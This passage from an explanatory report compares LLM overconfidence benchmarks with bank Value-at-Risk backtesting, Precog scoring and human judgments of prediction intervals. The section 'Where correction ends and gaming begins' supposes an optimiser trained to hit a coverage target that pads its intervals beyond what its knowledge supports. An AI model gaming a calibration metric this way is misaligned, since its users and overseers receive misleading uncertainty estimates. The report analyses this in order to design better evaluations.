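(log U − log L) + (2/α) × distance,

where U and L are now the ends of the interval themselves, and the distance runs from the logarithm of the answer to the logarithm of the nearer end. Counted in powers of ten, the two intervals have widths of 2 and 6. At 90% nominal coverage, moving one end outward by a factor of ten costs 1, while missing the answer by a factor of ten costs 20. Honest quantiles still give the best expected score.

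The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. Lower scores are better.

| Nominal coverage | Hit rate, stated intervals | Hit rate, token probabilities | Score, stated intervals | Score, conformal correction | Score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 20.8 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 42.7 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 109.0 | 191.0 |

When the coverage target rises from 90% to 95%, the penalty for a miss and the score of the stated intervals both double. This would happen if the model hardly changed its intervals and misses made up nearly all of the score.

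### A possible cause

*LLMs are Overconfident* explains the flat hit rates with a "perception tunnel". On this account, the model infers a full distribution for the answer, but each reply draws on only a slice of it, containing a share β of the probability. An interval with the correct nominal coverage of 1 − α for the slice therefore contains only β × (1 − α) of the full distribution. If β is 0.65, coverage is 58.5% at a nominal 90% and 64.9% at a nominal 99.8%, so it levels off near β however high a nominal level the user requests.

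The theory also implies a remedy. If the slice falls in a random place each time, a user can ask the same question many times, then take the 5% quantile of the lower ends and the 95% quantile of the upper ends. The paper proves that the resulting interval approaches the correct 90% interval for any β, but reports no experiment with it. The tunnel is an assumption, since hit rates would also be flat if the percentage in the prompt had little effect on the reply.

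### What the corrections changed

The main correction, conformal prediction, used held-out questions to widen every interval by the same amount, and it brought hit rates close to their nominal levels. The paper doesn't report average widths, but the interval ends and the answers are all whole powers of ten, so the correction must have moved each end by at least a factor of ten. An interval of 10¹² to 10¹⁴ would become 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ or wider.

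Even so, the average score across the three models improved by 25% at a nominal 90%, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. Widening the intervals reduced the penalty for misses by more than it increased the penalty for width, so most of the widening corrected intervals that had been too narrow. Some of it was probably unnecessary, because questions that the model already answered well got the same extra width as the rest.

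The other correction, tested only on GPT-4o-mini, does not use the stated interval. The model replies with a single exponent, and the researchers record the probability it assigned to each likely exponent. They add exponents to a set, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passes the nominal coverage, then score the range from the smallest exponent in the set to the largest.

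At a nominal 90%, this raised the hit rate from 63% to 85% but worsened the score from 27.9 to 33.3. The new intervals were worse overall because of extra width, more distant misses or both, neither of which the hit rate measures. For example, one unlikely exponent far from the others can widen the range a lot while adding little coverage.

### QuantSightBench

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) tested 11 newer models on forecasts of real events. Their 1,000 questions come from news articles and have numerical answers, such as the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' documented knowledge cutoffs. Each model gave 90% intervals in three settings: with the question alone, with a short background note, and with a tool for searching about 320,000 earlier news articles.

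No model reached a 90% hit rate with the search tool, although the prompt told the models to use wide intervals if they found no relevant articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest hit rate, 61.5%.

Background notes generally improved both hit rates and scores. The search tool helped open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 most, but some models did not benefit. GPT-5.1's hit rate was 76% to 78% with background notes, depending on reasoning effort, and 74.6% with search.

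Qin and Andriushchenko also compute the interval score on a log scale. This requires positive numbers and heavily penalises lower ends near zero, since an interval that starts at exactly zero is infinitely wide on this scale. GPT-5.1 scored clearly better than GPT-5.4 despite a slightly lower hit rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a hit rate of 68% but a relatively poor score. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to wide intervals that still miss, but narrow intervals with distant misses could produce the same hit rate and score.

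In one comparison, mild pressure towards coverage made two models' intervals more reliable and more useful. When the prompt asked for an interval without naming a level, GPT-5.4 had a hit rate of 68% and a score of 11.4. Naming the 90% level raised its hit rate to 75% and improved its score to 7.3. The same change raised Claude Opus 4.6's hit rate from 67% to 74% and improved its score from 10.7 to 7.0.

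### Models released later in 2026

Newer models can still be badly overconfident. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models simulated datasets and asked for 95% confidence intervals for causal quantities, such as the average effect of a treatment. Only 39% of the 2,231 intervals contained the true value. The figure was 46% for GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first on the paper's more realistic exam. Coverage fell from 79% on clean data to 29% on the data with the worst measurement noise.

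In 72% of the misses, the model's best estimate was close to the truth but the interval around it was too narrow. The typical interval of this kind needed to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the truth. Widening every interval by that factor would raise coverage from 39% to at least 61%, still far below 95%. Nearly all the failed analyses that Leban and colleagues examined used standard methods for calculating intervals, as did the successful ones, so the models were not just guessing at a width.

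An interval can also miss because it is in the wrong place. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on forecasting FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. The researchers replayed each game 1,000 times from the same point to find the true distribution of outcomes. The models, mostly running at their lowest reasoning settings, gave 90% intervals that contained between 22% and 77% of outcomes.

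At the longest horizon, 56% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75% quantile, when at most 25% should have. The models had underestimated how much the civilisations would grow. Widening these intervals would raise the hit rate, but moving them upward would raise it without making them as wide.

In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) asked models for 80% intervals for the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres, such as adding an AI voice agent. The best forecasters' intervals covered between 80% and 100% of the effects, so they were, if anything, too wide. If errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval that covers 95% is about 53% wider than it needs to be. Intervals from Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash often covered only 11% to 50% of the effects. Developers therefore need to check whether a model is overconfident on their task, rather than assume that it is.

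### Where correction ends and gaming begins

Widening an interval corrects overconfidence until the interval reaches the range that the forecaster's knowledge supports. Widening it further is gaming. Suppose a model's 90% intervals cover 65% of true values, all questions are equally hard, and errors are normal and centred on zero. The intervals would need to be 1.76 times as wide to reach 90% coverage. Tripling their width would raise coverage to 99.5% and give about the same interval score as leaving them unchanged.

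In this simple case, the hit rate shows where to stop, because it reaches 90% at exactly the right width. It is no longer a reliable guide when some questions are harder than others. In the earlier example of easy and hard drives, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 minutes, suppose a model's 90% intervals are correct for the easy drives but cover only half of the hard ones.

| Intervals | Coverage, easy / hard | Overall coverage | Average width (minutes) | Average interval score |
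|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 90% / 50% | 70% | 3.67 | 13.0 |
| All made 1.91 times as wide | 99.8% / 80% | 90% | 7.01 | 9.8 |
| Only the hard ones widened | 90% / 90% | 90% | 6.58 | 8.25 |

Rewarding an optimiser for reaching a 90% hit rate does not favour the last row over the one above it. Widening every interval improves the score, because the loss on easy drives is smaller than the gain on hard ones. But it leaves the intervals for easy drives almost twice as wide as they should be, and those for hard ones too narrow.

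Other figures can help to separate correction from padding, but the two main studies report only some of them.

| Figure | What it can show | FermiEval | QuantSightBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score | Whether extra width saves more in misses than it costs | Yes | Yes |
| Width against a simple baseline | Whether the intervals are narrower than ones that need no special knowledge | No | No |
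| Coverage by difficulty | Whether easy questions are padded while hard ones fall short | No | In part |

The interval score is the most useful single figure because it gets worse when a model widens its intervals too far. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their version as a reward for reinforcement learning, much as RLCR uses the Brier score for stated confidence. But the score combines width with accuracy, so a model that finds better information can improve its score while still making its intervals wider than necessary.

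To compare coverage by difficulty, Qin and Andriushchenko group questions by the size of the true answer. Most models covered over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because an unexpectedly high outcome can both put a question in a higher group and fall outside the model's interval.

The number of search rounds is a better guide to difficulty, since the model chooses it before anyone knows the outcome. Across all models, coverage fell from about 86% on questions with one round to 65% on questions with five. Training that widened every interval equally until overall coverage reached 90% would therefore probably make the intervals on easy questions wider than necessary.

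The paper also finds that intervals tend to be wider, relative to the true answer, when the midpoint is further off. This suggests that models give wider intervals for harder questions, but the measure exaggerates the link. It divides both width and error by the true answer, so both look large when that answer is unexpectedly small.

Some other benchmarks do include simple baselines. In Lee and colleagues' FreeCiv test, no model beat a baseline that added the changes seen in other games to the current value. The best model's error score was 0.40, compared with 0.07 for the baseline, although the models never saw the results from those other games. *OpenEstimate* (2025) had six models give probability distributions for real-world quantities, and found these worth about as much as five samples of actual data.

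Siddiqui and Perera first compare models with a baseline that predicts no effect, with an interval of zero width. The nine models they ranked improved on its interval score by 53% to 77%, but even heavily padded intervals could beat this baseline, because it misses almost every outcome and is penalised each time.

The baseline for the 33 real organisational changes is tougher. It also predicts no effect, but its width is based on how much the outcome normally varied when nothing had changed. At least eight of the twelve models beat it on average. A model that knew nothing about the effects and padded its intervals would be expected to lose to this baseline, even if every interval contained the true value.

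## Observation: banks, paid forecasters and human judges

Banks and paid forecasters have money at stake, unlike these language models, which were not paid for wide or narrow intervals. Large banks have sent their supervisors a risk limit for every trading day since the late 1990s.

### Value-at-Risk and the traffic-light rule

A bank's Value-at-Risk (VaR) is a loss that it expects to exceed only rarely. If its one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. The VaR defines a one-sided prediction interval with 99% nominal coverage, running from a loss of $10 million up to any profit. The interval has no upper limit, so the size of the VaR is used in place of width.

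Regulators let large banks use their own risk models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses. A larger value at risk (VaR) means more capital, which is expensive, so banks have a reason to keep their VaR small. To stop them from making it too small, supervisors count exceptions, the days on which the loss was larger than the VaR.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standard for bank supervision, sorts banks into coloured zones by the number of exceptions in 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions. The zone determines a multiplier on the bank's capital requirement.

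| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 or 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank from using its model. A single trading desk must switch to a standard formula if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. A day with no VaR or no profit figure counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by leaving out difficult days.

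The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the boundaries. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions, while a model that covers only 98% of days has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. No single cut-off keeps both errors low, so the committee chose three zones. The step from 1.50 to 1.70 is meant to correct a model with 98% coverage. It raises capital by about 13%, which is how much larger a 99% VaR is than a 98% VaR when profits are normally distributed.

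This version of the rule dates from January 2023, but older versions are still in use. Under the older rules, the multiplier runs from 3 to 4 and applies to a ten-day VaR. The new rules, set out in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, base the capital requirement on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, although supervisors still count exceptions against VaR. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* (2025) reports that delays in adopting the new rules had kept VaR-based capital models in use for longer.

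### What padding costs a bank

The traffic-light rule does not penalise too few exceptions, so only the capital requirement discourages padding. The table shows the estimated combined effect for a bank whose daily profits are normally distributed around zero, assuming capital equals VaR times the multiplier.

| True coverage | VaR, relative to honest | Chance of amber or red | Average multiplier | Average capital, relative to honest |
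|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 133% | 0.0% | 1.50 | 131% |
| 99.5% | 111% | 0.9% | 1.50 | 109% |
| 99% | 100% | 10.8% | 1.53 | 100% |
| 98% | 88% | 56.1% | 1.66 | 96% |
| 97% | 81% | 87.2% | 1.82 | 96% |
| 95% | 71% | 99.5% | 1.97 | 91% |

An honest bank's average multiplier is only 1.7% above the minimum, so it could save at most that much by never having an exception. Padding its VaR by a third would cost it far more. Under the formula, a bank can even gain by understating its risk, because the multiplier can rise by at most a third, however many exceptions occur. So if banks pad their VaR, they must either fear something outside the formula, such as losing approval for their model, or be padding by accident.

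### Far fewer exceptions than expected

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) uses confidential daily records from six large US banks, mostly covering January 1998 to March 2000. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Perignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) covers the six largest Canadian banks, using daily figures that a program extracted from graphs in the banks' annual reports.

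| Banks | Trading days | Exceptions expected | Exceptions observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six US banks, all days | 3,640 | 36 | 16 |
| Same banks, August to October 1998 | 385 | 4 | 14 |
| Same banks, all other days | 3,255 | 33 | 2 |
| Six Canadian banks | 7,354 | 74 | 2 |

Apart from three months of turmoil after Russia defaulted on its debt, the US banks had about one-sixteenth as many exceptions as accurate models would have produced. The Canadian banks had even fewer. Perignon and colleagues estimate from past VaRs that these banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

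Some individual records are extreme. At one US bank, the average VaR was more than three times the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days. *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?* (Wang and Deng, 2006), an earlier study of the Canadian data, calculated that Bank of Montreal could have cut its VaR by 80% and still had only 10 exceptions in 1,268 days, fewer than the 13 expected. The bank lost money on only 28 of those days, so even a VaR of zero would have covered almost 98% of the days.

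A large VaR could still be useful if it rose and fell with the bank's risk. Berkowitz and O'Brien tested this by comparing the banks' models, which track thousands of market prices, with a simple model (GARCH). The simple model uses only recent profits to predict how variable tomorrow's profit will be. Its average VaR was lower at five of the six banks, and it had 43 exceptions, close to the expected 36. The largest losses beyond its VaR were about the same size as those beyond the banks' VaRs. The banks were therefore setting aside more capital without getting better protection against extreme losses.

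### Caution, fees and diversification

Banks could have produced these records, which look like coverage gaming, without trying to influence the count of exceptions. For example, a bank's reported profit usually includes fees, while its VaR covers only changes in the value of its holdings. Steady fee income offsets trading losses, so fewer days count as exceptions. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its daily results, the average exception rate rose to about 1%. However, the three banks with the most excessive VaRs still had almost no exceptions, so fees can't explain their records.

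Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models on profits that included fees and revenue from trading within the day, and that this can lead supervisors to accept faulty models. The current Basel rule excludes fees. It also requires a second count of days when losses exceeded the model's forecast, based on the profit the bank would have made if it had kept the previous day's holdings, and uses the higher count.

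Adding up separate VaRs has a similar effect. Suppose a bank has two trading desks of equal size whose profits are normally distributed and unrelated. The desks rarely have terrible days at the same time, so the bank's true VaR is only 1.41 times that of one desk. If the bank adds the two figures, the total is 41% too high and covers 99.95% of days. With four such desks, the total is twice the true VaR, and the bank would expect an exception about once in 600,000 days.

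Several of the most conservative US banks used this method extensively, as regulations at the time required whenever a bank built its overall VaR from separate ones. Perignon and colleagues also attribute part of the Canadian overstatement to underestimated diversification, alongside extreme caution.

The remaining explanation is that banks responded deliberately to the count of exceptions. Berkowitz and O'Brien note that the regulatory test was one-sided and may have encouraged conservative forecasts. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, adds the supervisor's asymmetric penalties to their list of causes. Wang and Deng suggest that banks also feared the reaction of investors and clients, who might see any exception as a sign of danger.

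The most conservative US banks had less experience with risk models and generally used less sophisticated ones. This fits with banks padding as insurance because they don't trust their own forecasts. But inexperienced banks may also be more likely to add up separate VaRs, and none of these studies separates the two explanations. The evidence shows that a one-sided count allows gross padding to continue for years, but not how much of the padding was intentional.

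The Basel standard now also checks a desk's risk model by comparing the daily profits it calculates with those the desk's holdings would actually have made. A green rating requires a rank correlation above 0.80 between the two, and cumulative distributions that differ by less than 0.09 at every point. This tests whether the model contains the right information, but it would not detect a bank that calculated its profits correctly and then doubled the resulting VaR.

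### Christoffersen's test

A count of exceptions also doesn't show when they happened. In 1998, the economist Peter Christoffersen proposed a test that takes timing into account. As Askanazi and colleagues state it, the test requires each hit to be independent of the others and to have the nominal probability. If yesterday's miss makes a miss today more likely, the forecaster has failed to use information it already had.

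The test for independence has three steps:

1. Divide the days into those that followed a miss and those that followed a hit.
2. Calculate the miss rate in each group.
3. Compare how probable the observed sequence is with two separate miss rates and with one rate for all days.

The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities. If misses really are independent, it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Adding it to a similar statistic for the overall miss rate gives a combined test:

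combined statistic = coverage statistic + independence statistic.

Suppose a bank has 10 exceptions in 1,000 days, the number a 99% VaR should produce. The independence statistic is about 0.2 if no two fall on consecutive days and about 90 if all ten do. The hit rate is 99% in both cases, but in the second the bank failed to raise its VaR after a crisis had begun.

Something similar happened at one of the US banks that Berkowitz and O'Brien studied. It had 6 exceptions in 581 days, almost exactly the expected number, so its coverage statistic was only 0.007. But five of the six fell between August and October 1998, and the bank's independence statistic was 4.00, just high enough to fail. A second bank passed the coverage test with a statistic of 1.70 but clearly failed the independence test with 7.11.

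The coverage part of the test also detects padding, because it rejects miss rates that are too low as well as too high. It rejected the model of a bank with one exception in 746 days, which the traffic-light rule would have left in the green zone. Berkowitz and O'Brien could not calculate the statistics for a bank with no exceptions in 573 days, although an accurate model would have only a 0.3% chance of producing that record.

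Forecasts that contain no information about the day can still pass the tests of coverage and independence. A forecaster who randomly issues either the whole number line or the empty set can pass, as can the climatological forecaster, who always issues the same interval, because their misses are independent and occur at the right rate. The independence test uses only the record of past hits, not the width of the intervals or anything else the forecaster knew.

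### Padding in calm years, shortfalls in a crisis

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, followed five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis that began in 2007. Over the whole period, four of the five had exception rates not significantly different from 1%, which would pass a test that only counts exceptions. But nearly all the exceptions happened during the crisis.

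Before the crisis, the banks had almost no exceptions, and their average VaRs were about twice as large as needed. During the crisis, exception rates were between 2.7% and 4% at three banks and about 5% and 10% at the other two. Coverage was too high in the calm years and too low in the crisis, as with the easy and hard drives.

Slow models explain much of this pattern. The size of the banks' profits and losses changed from day to day and week to week, while most of the variation in their VaRs took more than a quarter to appear. The padded VaRs still contained some information, since before the crisis a higher VaR generally preceded a larger profit or loss the next day. A later study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O’Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), found that VaRs became too conservative again after the crisis.

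Some banks may also understate their risk deliberately. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly records from large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada. An accurate model would average 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

A one-standard-deviation drop in a bank's equity capital led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, even after Begley and colleagues controlled for differences between banks and for market-wide shocks. Banks that are short of capital have the most to gain from reporting a low VaR, because this lowers their capital requirement immediately and they face a penalty only later, if at all.

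To separate this motive from bad modelling, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the boundary between four and five exceptions. Banks just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below. They argue that a bank in the amber zone already bears much of the burden of extra supervision, so it has less to lose from another exception. The comparison isolates this motive only if the quality of banks' models does not also change sharply at the boundary. A bank with five exceptions may have a slightly worse model or face a more turbulent market, though it would be surprising if that alone produced such a large jump.

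Recent US figures again suggest that banks' VaRs are cautious. In a quarter of 63 trading days, 34 banks with accurate 99% VaRs would have about 21 exceptions in total. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* describes models under strain between late 2021 and early 2023, when about three dozen banks had 10 to 30 exceptions per quarter, which is close to normal. The earlier quarters had no more than seven each, which is too few. Supervisors still punish clusters of exceptions. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports that the US Federal Reserve raised the bank's multiplier to 3.5 after its third successive cluster.

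### Precog: paying for a price range

Precog pays forecasters directly for narrow intervals. It runs on Bittensor, a network that rewards participants, known as miners, with cryptocurrency. Miners forecast the lowest and highest price that a cryptocurrency will reach over the next hour. Coin Metrics' *Interval Forecast Evaluation* gives the score, where higher is better:

score = inclusion factor × width factor.

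The inclusion factor is the share of seconds in the hour when the price is inside the interval. The width factor is the share of the interval that overlaps the range of observed prices. The score multiplies these two factors, so it is a hit-rate blend, but its "hits" are seconds within one forecast instead of separate forecasts.

Suppose the price rises steadily from $60,000 to $60,400 during the hour.

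| Forecast | Inclusion factor | Width factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 to $60,400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $59,900 to $60,500 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| $60,100 to $60,500 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| $60,100 to $60,300 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| $50,000 to $70,000 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The heavily padded forecast in the last row contains every price but earns almost nothing. A very narrow interval also earns little, because a moving price is rarely inside it. Both factors are ratios, so the score doesn't depend on the currency or need a separate width penalty.

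In hindsight, the best interval is exactly the observed range. A miner has to choose an interval before knowing that range, and the rule sets no level of caution. In a simple case, the miner knows the range's midpoint but not its width, and the price spends equal time at every level in the range. An interval twice as wide as the range then scores 0.5, as does an interval half as wide. If the miner thinks the range is equally likely to be larger or smaller than expected by any given factor, and that small differences are more likely than large ones, the best width is the median range.

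That interval contains the hour's entire range only half the time. The share of prices it contains depends on how uncertain the miner is. If the logarithm of the range is normally distributed, the best interval contains about 85% of prices on average when the standard deviation is 0.5, and about 76% when it is 1. The rule doesn't specify a nominal coverage, so a user can't treat a winning forecast as a 90% interval.

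The payment rule may also encourage miners to take risks. Coin Metrics ranks the miners in each round and gives the best a share of 1, the next 0.9, the next 0.81 and so on. A miner who always has ten rivals ahead gets a share of 0.35. One who comes first half the time and has twenty rivals ahead the other half gets 0.56 on average. Miners may earn more by submitting unusually wide or narrow intervals that occasionally win than by submitting the interval with the best expected score. The documentation describes these rules but doesn't include the intervals miners have submitted, so it is unclear from the documentation whether they take such risks.

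### When people prefer a narrow wrong answer

People who judge intervals without a formula also penalise width, sometimes more than they penalise a miss. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster gave participants a question, its correct answer and two estimates, and asked which estimate was better. One question was about US federal spending on education in 1987, which was $22.5 billion. Most participants preferred an estimate of $18 billion to $20 billion over one of $20 billion to $40 billion, although only the wider one contained the answer.

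Yaniv and Foster explain such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Their model can be written as a loss, where lower is better:

|t − m|/g + w × ln g.

Here t is the true value, m is the middle of the interval, g is its width and w is the weight a person gives to informativeness. The first part measures the error relative to the width, so a $3 billion miss counts more against a narrow interval than against a wide one. The second part penalises width.

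In the education example, the relative error is 0.375 for the wide estimate and 1.75 for the narrow one. The wide estimate is ten times as wide as the narrow one, which adds 2.3w to its loss, so a person prefers the narrow estimate if w is above 0.6.

That preference isn't necessarily a mistake. At 90% nominal coverage, the interval score is 20 for the wide estimate and 52 for the narrow one, so the wide one is better. At 50% nominal coverage, the penalty for a miss is smaller, and the narrow estimate is better, with a score of 12 against 20. Without a stated coverage level, a participant could reasonably treat both ranges as rough guesses and choose the one that gives a better idea of the amount.

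A developer who wants 90% intervals will have difficulty using human ratings to keep them from becoming too wide. Under Yaniv and Foster's model, the best width is the forecaster's average absolute error divided by the weight w. For normally distributed outcomes and w = 0.6, that interval covers only about 49% of outcomes, and a higher w lowers coverage further. A 90% interval would be best only if w were about 0.24, but a rater with that weight would have chosen the wide estimate in the education example.

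Human raters of this kind would reject a commute forecast of "between one minute and ten hours", but an optimiser trained on their ratings would learn to give intervals that are much too narrow. The pressure towards narrow intervals could be stronger if raters don't know the answer, because they can then see an interval's width but not whether it missed. A developer could ask raters how narrow an interval has to be for a particular decision, and separately use the actual outcomes to measure coverage.
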